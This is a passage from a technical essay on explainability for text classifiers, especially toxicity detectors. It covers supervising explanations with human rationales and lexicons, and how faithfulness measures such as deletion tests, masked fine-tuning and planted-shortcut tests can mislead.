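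The five conditions separate two cases that are both called "leakage". Extra information hidden inside a named concept breaks the interpretation condition, because the name is then wrong or incomplete. Extra information in a separate, unnamed part lowers coverage. Moreau and colleagues object to such side channels as well, because part of the prediction bypasses the concepts. That is a real loss, but the reader can see it if the explanation gives the size of the unnamed part, as Steerling-8B does with its residual.

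The difference would matter to a moderator. Suppose a toxicity classifier has learned to treat "finna" as a sign of toxicity and gives a friendly post a raw score of 1.8, or a probability of 0.86. If the dialect cue leaks into the insult concept, the explanation might show "insult: 0.77", which contributes 2.3 before the constant of −0.5, and the moderator would look for an insult that isn't there. If the cue goes into a separate part, the explanation might show contributions of 0.3 from "insult" and 2.0 from "unnamed". The moderator still wouldn't know that "finna" was the cause, but would see that the named concepts had little to do with the decision. Espinosa Zarlenga sets aside accidental cues like this as a problem for neural networks in general, but in toxicity detection they are one of the main reasons for wanting an explanation.

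## Does supervision change what the classifier uses, or only what it shows?

Supervision can train a toxicity classifier to highlight "the biggest idiot" instead of "the planet". The classifier may now base its label on the insult, or it may reach the label exactly as before and have learned only which words to highlight.

If supervision changes what the classifier uses, its mistakes and its accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of text should change, and deleting the marked words should affect its predictions more than before. If supervision changes only what the classifier shows, the words it marks should match people's choices more closely, while the labels it predicts stay much the same.

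Comprehensiveness and sufficiency give only limited evidence here, because both depend on the words the classifier displays as well as on the classifier itself. Suppose a classifier relies on "idiot" but displays "planet", and deleting "planet" lowers the probability of "toxic" from 0.95 to 0.93. If training changes only the display, so that it shows "idiot", deleting the displayed word might lower the probability to 0.40. Comprehensiveness would then rise from 0.02 to 0.55, although the classifier still predicts labels in the same way. Better evidence comes from things that the supervision did not train directly, such as the labels or a separate post-hoc explanation.

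Some lexicon results clearly show a change in what the classifier uses. When Liu and Avci suppressed identity terms, the toxicity score of "I am gay" fell sharply, so the prediction itself changed. The effect of training that promotes words is harder to determine. The best measurements come from classifiers trained on human rationales.

### Training attention on marked words

Mathew, Saha and colleagues (2020), in *HateXplain*, published the marked posts and a way to train on them. Annotators highlighted five to six tokens in the average toxic post, and the average post in the dataset has 23 tokens. For each post, Mathew and colleagues average the annotators' marks and apply a softmax to get target attention weights. They add a temperature setting because a plain softmax is too flat. In an eight-word post where every annotator marks only "idiot", a plain softmax would give that word a target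 of just 0.28. Normal posts have no marks, so all their words get equal targets.

They trained BERT to match these targets with the summary token's attention weights in the final layer, and did the same with a recurrent network that has one attention layer. They also explained each classifier with LIME, which the attention loss does not train. Agreement in the table is token F1:

| Classifier | Macro F1 on labels | Agreement: attention | Agreement: LIME | Comprehensiveness: attention | Comprehensiveness: LIME |
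|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent, labels only | 0.614 | 0.369 | 0.386 | 0.278 | 0.308 |
| Recurrent, with marks | 0.629 | 0.506 | 0.407 | 0.281 | 0.343 |
| BERT, labels only | 0.674 | 0.497 | 0.468 | 0.447 | 0.436 |
| BERT, with marks | 0.687 | 0.411 | 0.452 | 0.424 | 0.500 |

In the recurrent network, supervision seems to have changed both what the classifier uses and what it shows. Agreement between attention and the human marks rose by 0.137, while LIME's agreement with the same marks rose by only 0.021. Because LIME tests the network's output, its small rise suggests that the network came to depend a little more on the words people marked. But most of the improvement appears only in the attention weights, and deleting the high-attention words hurt the prediction no more than before.

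BERT's attention agreed less with people's marks after training on them, and the overlap of whole spans fell from 0.130 to 0.120. Attention's sufficiency worsened from 0.057 to 0.160. LIME's agreement with people's marks also fell slightly, while its comprehensiveness rose. Mathew and colleagues note the lower agreement but don't explain it. Agreement may have fallen partly because they chose the weight of the attention loss, 100, for its effect on classification rather than on the quality of the explanations.

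The classifier's errors still changed. Mathew and colleagues measure bias with three scores, each of which is the chance that the classifier rates a random toxic post as more toxic than a random normal one. Each score is averaged over ten communities, with more weight on those where the classifier does worst. With supervision, BERT's score rose from 0.762 to 0.807 when both posts mention the same community. When only the normal post mentions the community, a low score points to false alarms, and BERT's rose from 0.709 to 0.745. When only the toxic post mentions it, a low score points to missed abuse, and BERT's rose from 0.757 to 0.763.

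For BERT, then, the evidence suggests that supervision changed what the classifier uses, but that the explanation does not show the change. These are single figures with no spread over repeated runs, so the smaller differences are hard to trust. Mathew and colleagues write that supervision improved every bias score, but the recurrent network's false-alarm score worsened, falling from 0.662 to 0.636.

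### Supervising one attention head

In *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection*, Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues (2025) got BERT's attention to match human rationales more closely by training a much smaller part of it. BERT has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, and every head computes its own attention weights. Their method, Supervised Rational Attention, trains one of these 144 heads, head 7 in layer 8. Layers are numbered from 0, so three more follow layer 8 before the classifier produces its label.

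The loss is

L = L_task + α · (1/n) Σ_i (a_i − r_i)²

where n is the number of tokens, a_i is the share of the head's attention on token i, and r_i is 1 if at least half of the annotators who marked the post marked that token, and 0 otherwise. The second term applies only to toxic posts with marks, and α is 10 in the main experiments.

The attention shares add up to 1, but every marked token has a target of 1, so the head can't reach all the targets when a post has several marked tokens. The penalty is lowest when the head divides its attention equally among the marked tokens. For "she is the biggest idiot on the planet", with "biggest" and "idiot" marked and BERT's special tokens left out, equal attention to all eight words gives a penalty of 0.20. Putting all the attention on "idiot" gives 0.13, and putting half on each marked word gives 0.06.

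The next table compares the result with two baselines. One is the ordinary BERT of Mathew and colleagues, whose figures Eilertsen and colleagues copied from that group's paper. The other is Eilertsen and colleagues' own BERT with α set to 0, explained by the same head without supervision.

| Measure | BERT, earlier paper | Same head, α = 0 | Same head, α = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap with human rationales (span F1) | 0.130 | 0.019 | 0.539 |
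| Token F1 | 0.497 | 0.122 | 0.651 |
| Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | 0.447 | not reported | 0.417 |
| Sufficiency (lower is better) | 0.057 | not reported | −0.013 |
| Macro F1 on labels | 0.674 | 0.671 | 0.682 |
| Bias: both posts mention the community | 0.762 | 0.717 | 0.714 |
| Bias: false alarms | 0.709 | 0.717 | 0.718 |
| Bias: missed abuse | 0.757 | 0.817 | 0.835 |

Agreement with people rose greatly by either comparison. Eilertsen and colleagues also describe the explanations as "more faithful" in their abstract. The deletion scores only partly support this, because sufficiency improved but comprehensiveness got slightly worse. Comprehensiveness varied by 0.019 between their five training runs, so the drop of 0.030 is modest. Part of the drop may come from the number of words deleted. Judging by its precision of 0.937 and recall of 0.579, the head highlights only about 60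 per cent as many tokens as people marked, whereas Mathew and colleagues deleted five tokens from every post.

Sufficiency could also have improved without any change in the classifier. Ordinary classifiers already respond to insults, so a head that learns to point at insults will score well on sufficiency even if nothing else changes. Deletion scores for α = 0, ideally with the human-marked words deleted from both classifiers' inputs, would have distinguished a change in the classifier from a change in the head alone.

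Compared with the earlier BERT, the classifier misses less abuse aimed at the listed communities but is worse at separating toxic from normal posts about the same community. Nearly all of this difference is already present at α = 0, so it must come from something in the set-up other than supervision. When Eilertsen and colleagues raised α from 0 to 100, span overlap rose from 0.019 to 0.572, while none of the three bias scores ended more than 0.004 from where it started. Macro F1 varied between 0.669 and 0.694 with no clear trend. These results are close to what one would expect if supervision changed only what the classifier shows.

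The results for different heads support the same conclusion. Any of the 12 heads in layer 8 could learn to match the human marks, with span overlap between 0.528 and 0.551 and almost no effect on accuracy. Eilertsen and colleagues interpret this as robustness. But if any head can be trained to do this with so little effect on accuracy, the label can't depend much on what that head did before training. It may not depend much on what the head does afterwards either, because the rest of the network can carry the evidence instead.

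In one example from Eilertsen and colleagues, a harmless post contains a reclaimed racial term. The supervised head puts 99 per cent of its attention on the term, and the classifier correctly labels the post normal. A moderator would therefore see a slur presented as the reason for the normal label. Eilertsen and colleagues see this as possible sensitivity to context. To me it looks more like the head finds words people would mark in a toxic post, whatever label the classifier then gives.

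The Portuguese experiment, on the Instagram comments about Brazilian politicians, gave a different result for fairness. As α rose from 0.05 to 20, the score for posts that mention the same community fell from 0.920 to 0.869, so strong supervision seems to have changed the predictions for the worse. The paper describes fairness on this dataset as stable, but it supports this with the English figures. The supervised head's comprehensiveness was 0.454, about half the 0.909 that LIME reached in earlier work with the same type of encoder.

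A 2022 method by Kim, Lee and Sohn, which Eilertsen and colleagues include in their comparison, shows nearly the reverse of the English pattern. It first trains BERT to predict human marks that have been hidden, then trains it on the labels. Its attention weights agree with people only slightly better than ordinary BERT's do (0.141 for span overlap), but its bias scores are the highest in the table, at 0.815, 0.748 and 0.854. Training on human marks can apparently help a classifier without making its displayed reasons agree much better with people's.

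### A display with no connection to the classifier

*UNIREX* (Chan, Sanjabi and colleagues, 2021) includes, as a point of comparison, a system in which supervision changes only what the classifier shows. One network predicts the label, and a separate network learns to reproduce human rationales. The two share no weights, so the human rationales cannot influence the label.

Other versions add losses that make the classifier depend on the highlighted words. Write CE(text) for the cross-entropy loss on a text. The loss for comprehensiveness is

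L_comp = max(−m, CE(full text) − CE(text without the explanation)) + m

and falls to zero once the classifier does worse by a margin m without the highlighted words. With m = 1, a classifier whose loss is 0.1 on the full text and 0.6 without those words has a penalty of 0.5. A similar loss for sufficiency penalises the classifier if it does worse on the highlighted words alone.

The table shows results on SST, together with accuracy on two kinds of review that the classifiers never saw in training:

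| Explanation | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | SST accuracy | Yelp accuracy | Amazon accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, ordinary classifier | 0.119 | 0.258 | 93.81 | 92.50 | 91.13 |
| Separate network, human marks only | 0.142 | 0.255 | 94.86 | 93.33 | 90.92 |
| Separate network, with deletion losses | 0.319 | 0.167 | 93.81 | 92.37 | 89.35 |
| Shared encoder, with deletion losses | 0.302 | 0.113 | 93.68 | 86.60 | 81.82 |

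The network that only imitates people got slightly better deletion scores than integrated gradients (run with three steps instead of the usual 50), even though it has no access to the classifier. People and classifiers both react to words such as "riveting", so a network that imitates people well can guess fairly well which words the classifier uses. A small improvement in deletion scores after supervision is therefore weak evidence that the classifier changed. The separate network's extra point of accuracy on SST is another reason for caution about crediting small gains to supervision, since the marks cannot have caused it.

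The deletion losses do change the classifier. They more than doubled comprehensiveness while the explanations still agreed closely with human rationales. But the change need not favour sensible words. Chan and colleagues also fixed the explanation in advance and trained only the classifier to depend on it. Comprehensiveness was 0.232 when the explanation was the words people had marked. It was 0.242 when the explanation was the unmarked words, and accuracy was still 93.47 per cent. Sufficiency was worse for the unmarked words, at 0.357 against 0.249, so the marked words did carry more of the evidence. Still, a developer can train a classifier to depend on almost any words, so a high score shows that the training worked but does not show that the words are good reasons.

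The improvement also came with lower accuracy on unfamiliar text. With a shared encoder, accuracy on Amazon reviews fell by more than nine points, although it varied by almost eight points between runs. With separate networks, it fell by less than two points.

Training on human marks causes a further problem when the classifier is wrong, because annotators mark reasons for the correct label. Chan and colleagues showed five people the explanations for 50 sentences and asked them to guess each model's prediction. They guessed correctly only 41 per cent of the time for one competing model, a selector and predictor trained with human marks. Its explanations overlapped well with the human marks, but its predictions were often wrong, so the highlighted words often supported a label the model had not given.

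### Accuracy on unfamiliar data

The best case for a change in use comes from tests on other datasets. Joshi and colleagues found that both lexicons and marked texts could raise accuracy on unfamiliar reviews, while accuracy on SST hardly moved. A change of display alone can't do that. Their experiments also show that the benefit depends on which scores the loss supervises. The figures below all use human rationales and a squared-error loss, and average three runs. The last column is macro F1 at judging whether one sentence follows from another, on pairs from an unfamiliar source:

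| Supervised scores | Amazon | Yelp | Long film reviews | Sentence pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.72 | 92.07 | 89.83 | 46.15 |
| Gradient | 90.58 | 92.17 | 90.00 | 54.23 |
| Attention | 91.88 | 94.70 | 95.83 | 48.60 |
| Learned by an added extractor | 85.08 | 82.32 | 82.50 | 46.98 |

Gradient and attention scores come from the classifier's own computation, so changing them tends to change that computation too. The learned extractor is the UNIREX design without its deletion losses, and its explanations are trained only to match the human marks. It made the classifier worse on all three kinds of review. Joshi and colleagues suspect that the missing deletion losses are the cause. LEXplain's local layer is more like this extractor than like the gradients, because it too computes its scores with a layer that isn't used to predict the label.

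These results suggest that gradient and attention supervision change what the classifier uses, but they don't show that it learned to rely on the marked words. Some details make me doubt that it did. Marking only 5 per cent of the training sentences, chosen because the ordinary model gave their words low scores, led to 96.50 per cent accuracy on long film reviews, slightly more than marking every sentence (95.50). Marking a random 15 per cent led to 86.22, less than the model scored with no marks. When Joshi and colleagues started from 1,000 labelled sentences, half an hour of marking, enough for 16 sentences, improved the classifier about as much as 24 hours of labelling. Sixteen sentences seem too few to teach a classifier which words matter in restaurant reviews. The extra loss may instead keep it from relying too heavily on a few words, regardless of which words the annotators marked.

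However, Huang and colleagues found that randomly placed marks soon made their network perform worse than it did with no marks, so the content of the marks clearly mattered in their experiments. The two effects could easily occur together.

### Supervision that never touches the explanation

A neat way to avoid training only the display is to leave the explanation out of the loss. Resck, Raimundo and Poco (2024), in *Exploring the Trade-off Between Model Performance and Explanation Plausibility of Text Classifiers*, do this because they don't want to "train the explainer". They give the classifier the human-marked words as a short text of their own and compare its response with its response to random words from the same post:

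L_marks = −ln( exp(z(marked words)) / Σ exp(z(sample)) )

Here z is the raw score for the correct label, and the sum covers the marked words and several random samples. Suppose "biggest idiot" has a raw score of 3 for "toxic", and two random samples, "she planet" and "is on", have scores of 0. The loss is then 0.09. If all three had the same score, the loss would be 1.10.

Training minimises w₁L_task + w₂L_marks, where the weights add up to 1. More weight on the marks should make the explanations more plausible but lower accuracy, since whole posts differ from fragments. Resck and colleagues therefore use an optimiser to find a range of weights, and keep each classifier that no other beats on both accuracy and plausibility. A developer can then choose how much accuracy to give up for more plausible explanations.

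Resck and colleagues tested small versions of BERT and a simple word-count classifier on hate speech, tweets and film reviews, and explained the classifiers' predictions afterwards with methods such as LIME. They report that explanations became significantly more plausible without losing faithfulness, with little or no drop in accuracy. Since the training loss never involves the explanation method, a consistent rise in agreement with human rationales has to come from the classifier. Of the designs that use human rationales, this one most directly supports the view that supervision changes what the classifier uses. It assumes, as they acknowledge, that the post-hoc method is faithful enough to detect the change.

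### When an unrelated loss has the same effect

*Hybrid Attribution Priors for Explainable and Robust Model Training* also reports results that would be expected if supervision changed what the classifier uses. On HWU64, a dataset of requests to a voice assistant, with only five training examples per label, supervision with word scores raised accuracy from 75.56 to 79.09 per cent and accuracy on deliberately altered requests from 62.36 to 70.63. Both deletion scores also improved. But on Banking77, also with five examples per label, the most accurate version was the one that only matched an earlier copy's gradient scores, even though those scores added no new information about which words matter. Its accuracy was 79.09 per cent, compared with 78.63 for the full method and 74.04 without supervision.

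A debiasing study shows why such comparisons matter. El Kacemi and colleagues trained their classifier of human rights judgments with an added loss meant to weaken stereotypes. The loss draws on a psychological theory that people judge social groups by warmth and competence. For 38 pairs of opposite words along these two dimensions, it pushes the two words' vectors apart until they point in clearly opposite directions, and it has no term for explanations.

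Over five training runs, the loss did not make the classifier fairer. The gap in how often it predicted a violation between cases with and without gender terms went from 0.149 to 0.156, and the corresponding gap for ethnicity went from 0.119 to 0.117. Average F1 fell from 0.670 to 0.656, which is within the variation between runs. The explanations, however, became less faithful by one measure. When El Kacemi and colleagues kept the 5 per cent of tokens with the highest Shapley scores and masked the rest, the prediction shifted by 0.170 with the loss and 0.128 without it. The shift was larger with the loss in every run, and also when they used integrated gradients. Comprehensiveness, another measure of faithfulness, hardly changed.

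They then repeated the experiment with the words paired at random, so the pairs no longer expressed stereotypes. Sufficiency worsened by almost the same amount, from 0.123 to 0.162, while accuracy and fairness again stayed flat. What the pairs expressed therefore made almost no difference. El Kacemi and colleagues leave open whether the classifier reaches its decisions differently or only the scores moved between words. They also summarise an earlier study by Brandl and colleagues, which applied five fairness methods to the same court's judgments and found that sufficiency barely changed, so fairness methods don't always worsen it.

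This result fits neither hypothesis neatly, because measured faithfulness changed without any clear change in the labels or in what people would see as good reasons. It also suggests a control for lexicon supervision. LEXplain's false alarms on African American English fell on one dataset and rose on the other, and either change could be a side effect of adding a strong loss. To test this, someone could train the same model with a list of equally common words unrelated to abuse. If the error rates changed just as much, the insults on the original list would not be the cause.

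## Do the usual tests measure faithfulness?

Most evidence on whether these explanations are faithful comes from training a new classifier on them or from deleting words. Both tests can give a high score to an explanation that is unrelated to how the original classifier chose its label.

### Explanations that give the label away

The retrained-classifier test can give a high score to explanations that tell a reader nothing about the reasons for a label. For example, a method could explain every prediction by printing the predicted label, such as "negative" for a hostile review. Ahia and colleagues train the new classifier to reproduce the original one's predictions, so this method would score 100 per cent in their version of the test. Rajagopal and colleagues use the correct labels, so in their version its score would equal the original classifier's accuracy.

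The same effect may have raised the score of SelfExplain's retrieved training phrases, which was 0.93, against 0.90 for the full text. SelfExplain retrieves these phrases by comparing training phrases with the sentence vector, and the main classifier computes the label from that same vector, so phrases close to the vector will tend to match the predicted label. For a review that "suffers from the lack of a compelling or comprehensible narrative", SelfExplain retrieved "empty theatres" and "tumble weed". Both phrases are clearly negative, like the review, but neither is about the narrative.

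The labels that the global layer predicts from these phrases also always matched the main classifier's. A new classifier that can infer SelfExplain's predicted label from the phrases can come close to SelfExplain's accuracy, which was 94.6 per cent on the development set. The classifier trained on full texts had to predict each label without this information. Rajagopal and colleagues suggest instead that the retrieved phrases help to disambiguate the text. Both explanations could be partly right, and the test can't distinguish between them.

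Using the correct labels causes another problem, because a faithful explanation of a mistake makes the correct label harder to predict, which lowers the score. In either version, a low score is more informative than a high one because it suggests that the explanation leaves out much of the evidence for the label.

EVAL-X, which Jethani and colleagues introduced in 2021, is a stricter test of the same kind. Its evaluator trains on texts with random words hidden and never on the explanations, so it can't learn a code in which, for example, a highlighted full stop means "negative". *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues, 2023) shows that a very simple program can pass it. The program counts how much more often each word occurs under one label than under the other. For a new film review, it takes the classifier's predicted label and highlights the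 words in the review most typical of that label.

The evaluator was right 83.7 per cent of the time when given ten such words and 92.4 per cent when given 100. The original classifier's accuracy was 92.5 per cent. Hsia and colleagues treated a drop of more than 10 per cent as a sign that an explanation encodes the label, so even the ten-word explanations passed this test.

This result matters for lexicon supervision because the program resembles a lexicon. In toxicity detection, it would highlight insults whenever the predicted label was "toxic". It would give identical explanations for any two classifiers that agreed on the label, even if one relied on insults and the other on dialect. A classifier trained to display insults could pass EVAL-X for the same reason. STRIPE-X, Puli and colleagues' test, penalises label information in the choice of highlighted words, so it should be harder to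 pass this way.

### Texts with words missing

Deletion tests, unlike the retrained-classifier test, run the original classifier, but on texts that differ from its training data. For example, the top 10 per cent of words from a long film review are usually disconnected fragments. Hooker and colleagues objected in 2019 that performance could fall because the texts are unusual and not because information is missing.

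Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, found that objection incomplete. They argue that, for a particular trained classifier, removing the words clearly caused the prediction to change. The problem is that people expect an explanation to reflect what the classifier learned from its data, but on unfamiliar input the size of the change also depends on accidents such as the random starting weights.

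Their example is a BERT classifier trained on single words from a sentiment dictionary. To explain a prediction, a researcher replaces the word with BERT's mask token and measures the change in the predicted probability. Suppose the classifier gives "riveting" a 0.95 probability of being positive. If it gives the mask token 0.50, the importance of "riveting" is 0.45. If a second training run gives the mask token 0.90 and "riveting" the same 0.95, the importance is 0.05. The training data contained no mask tokens, so it provides no basis for preferring either importance score.

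The method of removing words also affects the results. Hase and colleagues removed the same randomly chosen words in five ways. On SST-2, BERT's accuracy was up to 10.45 points lower when they replaced the words with vectors of zeros than when they used the mask token. Cutting the words out, the usual method in deletion tests, lowered RoBERTa's accuracy by up to 4.72 points more than blocking the encoder's attention to them.

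To remedy this, they also train on incomplete texts. Each training batch contains the original texts and a copy of each with only 5 to 50 per cent of its words. Average accuracy on full texts fell by 0.7 points over six datasets, while accuracy on texts with missing words rose by as much as 22.9 points.

Retraining classifiers with incomplete copies also changed the deletion scores. For yes-or-no reading questions, LIME's comprehensiveness was 52 points on ordinary classifiers and 36 on the retrained ones (100 points is a probability of 1). Hase and colleagues also tried random sets of words and kept the set with the best sufficiency. On pairs of sentences, this search reached −1.5 points with ordinary classifiers but a much worse 15.4 with the retrained ones. They conclude that unfamiliar fragments make it easier to find sets of words that push the probability to 0 or 1.

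Training on incomplete texts could also explain part of the fall in comprehensiveness. It teaches a classifier to use whatever clues remain, so deleting the most important words should affect its predictions less. The two kinds of classifier may therefore work differently, in which case the lower score is correct for the new one and doesn't show that the old score was wrong.

### Better scores for the same explanations

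Hsia and colleagues showed how much the strangeness of incomplete texts can distort the scores. They trained a detector to distinguish complete texts, explanations on their own, and texts with the explanation removed, and put it in front of an ordinary BERT classifier. Complete texts go to the classifier as usual, but the system returns a probability of 1 for the label when it receives only the explanation and 0 when the explanation has been removed.

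Suppose the classifier gives "I like this movie. The acting is great." a probability of 0.7 for "positive" and still gives 0.4 after someone removes the explanation. Comprehensiveness is 0.3. With the detector in place, the second probability becomes 0 and comprehensiveness rises to 0.7, the maximum for this text. The table shows what happened on long film reviews:

| Explanation | Comprehensiveness, ordinary classifier | Comprehensiveness, with detector |
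|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.18 | 0.89 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.26 | 0.83 |
| LIME | 0.38 | 0.82 |
| Random words | 0.01 | 0.65 |

F1 on the full reviews was 92.4 throughout, and the explanations of those reviews stayed the same. When the detector was used, even random words scored higher than LIME had without it. Sufficiency changed much less, because the classifier was already confident when given only the explanation.

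Training could produce a similar detector even if the developer never intended one. Chan and colleagues reward a classifier for losing confidence when the highlighted words are missing. The classifier can earn that reward by depending on those words in complete texts, or by recognising incomplete texts and treating them differently. Either would raise comprehensiveness, so a classifier trained on a deletion loss needs some other test as well.

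### Retraining after each deletion

Hooker and colleagues' solution was to delete the supposedly important parts of every training and test example and train a new model on what is left. The new model is then tested on the same kind of shortened text it was trained on. If its accuracy falls more than it does after random deletions, the deleted parts carried information about the label.

However, the procedure changes the model under test. Suppose a toxicity classifier relies on "idiot" and ignores "moron", although many posts contain both. An accurate explanation highlights "idiot". A new classifier trained without that word will learn to use "moron", and its accuracy may hardly fall. The explanation then looks poor even though it correctly described the original classifier.

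In *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023) also note that repeated training takes a lot of computation and that the deletions can leak the correct label to the new model. In an earlier version of the test, Madsen and others address the two-insult problem by recalculating the explanation after each round of deletions, so that "moron" is deleted next. This version still measures a series of new models rather than the one a moderation team would use.

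### Training a classifier for deletion

Madsen and colleagues therefore train the classifier once, in a way that makes texts with missing words normal input for it. Encoders such as RoBERTa are exposed to mask tokens in pretraining, but there the tokens replace only about 12 to 15 per cent of a text, and ordinary fine-tuning can make the model lose its ability to handle them. In *masked fine-tuning*, half of each training batch consists of complete texts. For each text in the other half, the program draws a masking rate between 0 and 100 per cent and masks that share of the tokens at random.

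They then check whether the training worked. If every token is masked, only the length of the text is left, so a sensible classifier should do about as well as always guessing the most common label. Classifiers with masked fine-tuning reached that level, but ordinary ones did worse. A second check compares the network's internal values on masked test texts with its values on randomly masked validation texts. It is needed because an explanation masks words selectively, which could produce unfamiliar patterns. Only the classifiers with masked fine-tuning passed consistently. Passing doesn't prove that the masked texts are familiar, since this kind of statistical test can only detect a problem.

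To score an explanation method, Madsen and colleagues mask the highest-ranked words, for example the top 10 per cent, and measure accuracy. They recalculate the ranking on the masked text, mask the next 10 per cent, and continue until nothing is left. The score is the area between the resulting accuracy curve and the curve for random masking, or roughly the average number of points by which accuracy falls below the random baseline. These are the results for RoBERTa on SST-2, averaged over five training runs:

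| Explanation method | Signed scores | Unsigned scores |
|---|---|---|
| Search for the most damaging order | 56.4 | – |
| Masking one word at a time | 51.6 | 16.6 |
| Integrated gradients | 31.8 | 13.7 |
| Gradient size | – | 12.2 |
| Gradient times input | −3.7 | 7.1 |

Signed word scores separate words that support the label from words that count against it, while unsigned scores show only how strongly each word matters. The difference is large because masking just the supporting words can flip the prediction. A method that removed all useful information in the first step would score about 30 here, so scores above 30 come from flipped predictions. Signed gradient times input did worse than random masking.

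Masked fine-tuning didn't reduce accuracy on complete texts for any of the 16 datasets, but it needed about twice as many passes through the training data and was sometimes unstable on two artificial datasets. Guide Labs, whose team includes Madsen, extends the idea to pretraining, so Steerling-8B learns to handle missing tokens from the start.

The test favours methods that work by masking words, since it scores them on how well they predict the effect of masking words. Those methods did best, and the search method maximises the test score directly. Madsen and colleagues expected this and acknowledge choosing one of several definitions of importance. They also couldn't measure how much masked fine-tuning improved the explanations, because the test would be invalid on a model without it.

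Madsen and colleagues point out that a self-explaining classifier doesn't come with a way to measure the faithfulness of its explanations, and that masked fine-tuning provides this measurement but no explanations. A developer can combine the two, but the masked texts have to be part of the training from the beginning, so a finished SelfExplain model can't be tested this way.

### Planting a reason and looking for it

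Researchers can avoid deletion altogether by creating a classifier whose reasons they already know. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, insert invented words into copies of real texts and set the labels according to a simple rule. They used three kinds of rule:

- One invented word decides the label by its presence.
- An invented word decides the label only if a second one is also in the text.
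- Two invented words are always present, and their order decides the label.

The last two imitate cues such as "3 out of 10", which can lead a classifier to ignore the rest of a film review even though "3" alone means nothing.

The altered texts add 20 per cent to the training data, so the classifier must still learn the ordinary task. Bastings and colleagues then checked that it used the planted rule. On test texts whose labels depend only on the invented words, their classifiers were at least 99.7 per cent accurate, while identical classifiers trained on the original data scored 50 per cent, which is chance. A faithful explanation of a classifier trained with the altered texts should therefore rank the invented words highest.

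The table gives the share of top-ranked words that were the planted ones, for SST-2:

| Classifier and method | One word | Two words together | Order of two words |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, gradient size | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| BERT, gradient times input | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| BERT, LIME | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 |
| Recurrent, gradient size | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Recurrent, gradient times input | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
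| Recurrent, LIME | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.85 |

Gradient size was almost perfect for BERT but found only half of the two-word rules in a recurrent network. Gradient times input did much better on the recurrent network than on BERT. Gradient size is the length of each word's gradient vector. When Bastings and colleagues averaged the numbers in that vector instead, BERT's score on the one-word rule fell from 0.99 to about 0.4. All their results come from single training runs.

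The great strength of this test is that the correct answer is known, but knowing it requires training a classifier on altered data. Madsen and colleagues argue that the results don't carry over to the classifier people want to explain, because faithfulness varies so much between models and tasks. A planted rule is also much more consistent than a real bias. In common datasets, for example, "finna" makes the toxic label more likely but doesn't decide it every time.

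*Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) reverses the design, using controlled data that should give the classifier no link between the label and particular words or positions. If an explanation method still consistently favours some of them, the preference must come from the method. The paper also uses this setting to check sufficiency and comprehensiveness, since a strongly biased method should score as relatively unfaithful. The same idea would suit lexicon supervision, where the training aims to create a preference for certain words.

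### Why the measures disagree

Gradient size ranked first for BERT in the planted-rule test but near the bottom for RoBERTa in Madsen and colleagues' masking test. Much of the difference is probably because gradient size is unsigned, so it can't distinguish words that support a label from words that count against it. That doesn't matter in the planted-rule test, where only the invented words matter, whatever their direction. But an ordinary review contains both kinds of words, so an unsigned method will mask some of the evidence against the label. Compared only with other unsigned methods, gradient size wasn't far behind.

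Guo, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *DeepFaith*, compare ten faithfulness measures and note that they often contradict one another. Four of the ten compare the size of the relevance scores with the size of the changes in the output. The other six use only how the scores rank the words. Shanklin and colleagues examine a similar split between sufficiency and comprehensiveness, which need only a set of top words, and *infidelity*, which measures how badly the scores predict changes in the output. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) adds another measure, whether the scores add up to the total change in output between the text and an empty baseline. Integrated gradients pass this test by design, regardless of their other faults.

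Even perfect measurements can disagree, because one number per word often can't describe how words work together. Take the post "you total idiot, you utter moron", with these invented effects on the probability of "toxic":

| Words deleted | Fall in probability |
|---|---|
| "idiot" | 0.02 |
| "moron" | 0.02 |
| "idiot" and "moron" | 0.65 |
| "total" | 0.05 |
| "utter" | 0.05 |
| "total" and "utter" | 0.10 |

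Either insult is enough for the label, so deleting just one changes little. An explanation built from single deletions ranks "total" and "utter" first. It is exactly right about the effect of deleting any one word, but its comprehensiveness is only 0.10. An explanation that gives each insult 0.33 is faithful to the effect of deleting both insults together and has a comprehensiveness of 0.65, but it is badly wrong about the effect of deleting only "idiot".

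The example also limits a theoretical result in *DeepFaith*. Guo and colleagues prove that one explanation can be the best on all ten measures, assuming that some set of scores gives the best possible match to the effects of every group of deletions. No such scores exist here, because "total" and "utter" would each need a higher score than either insult, yet the two insults would need a higher combined score than "total" and "utter". Sun likewise concludes that no single measure is enough for every task and application.

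### Testing a lexicon-supervised classifier

A fair test of LEXplain would start by training it and SelfExplain with masked fine-tuning, several times each. RoBERTa would be the natural encoder, since Madsen and colleagues have shown that masked fine-tuning works with it and SelfExplain already has a RoBERTa version. The researchers would need to confirm that both classifiers handle texts with whole phrases masked, because masking single tokens at random rarely removes a complete phrase while leaving the rest of the text intact.

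They could then compare each relevance score with the effect of masking its phrase, and also mask pairs of phrases to find cases like the two insults. They should report results separately for correct and incorrect predictions, and for harmless posts that contain a listed word, where the lexicon is most likely to mislead.

The baselines should include phrase length, listed words, and Hsia and colleagues' program, which is given the predicted label but no information about how the classifier reached it. If LEXplain's phrases predicted the effects of masking no better than these baselines, its relevance scores would add no information beyond the word list.

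A planted rule would be the most revealing test, because it can make the real reason for a prediction a word outside the lexicon. Researchers could add posts to the training data in which the invented word "vok" means toxic and "zib" means not toxic. Half of the posts with each label would also contain an insult from the lexicon, in a different phrase from the invented word, so the insult would not help predict the label in these posts. For a test post with "vok" and "idiot", they would first replace "vok" with "zib". If the prediction flips from toxic to not toxic, the classifier relies on the invented word, and a faithful explanation has to show it.

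If the prediction flips for both classifiers, but SelfExplain shows "vok" and LEXplain shows "idiot", the lexicon has made LEXplain show a more convincing reason instead of the real one. If the prediction flips for SelfExplain but stays toxic for LEXplain, the lexicon has changed what the classifier uses, and "idiot" may be the correct explanation.

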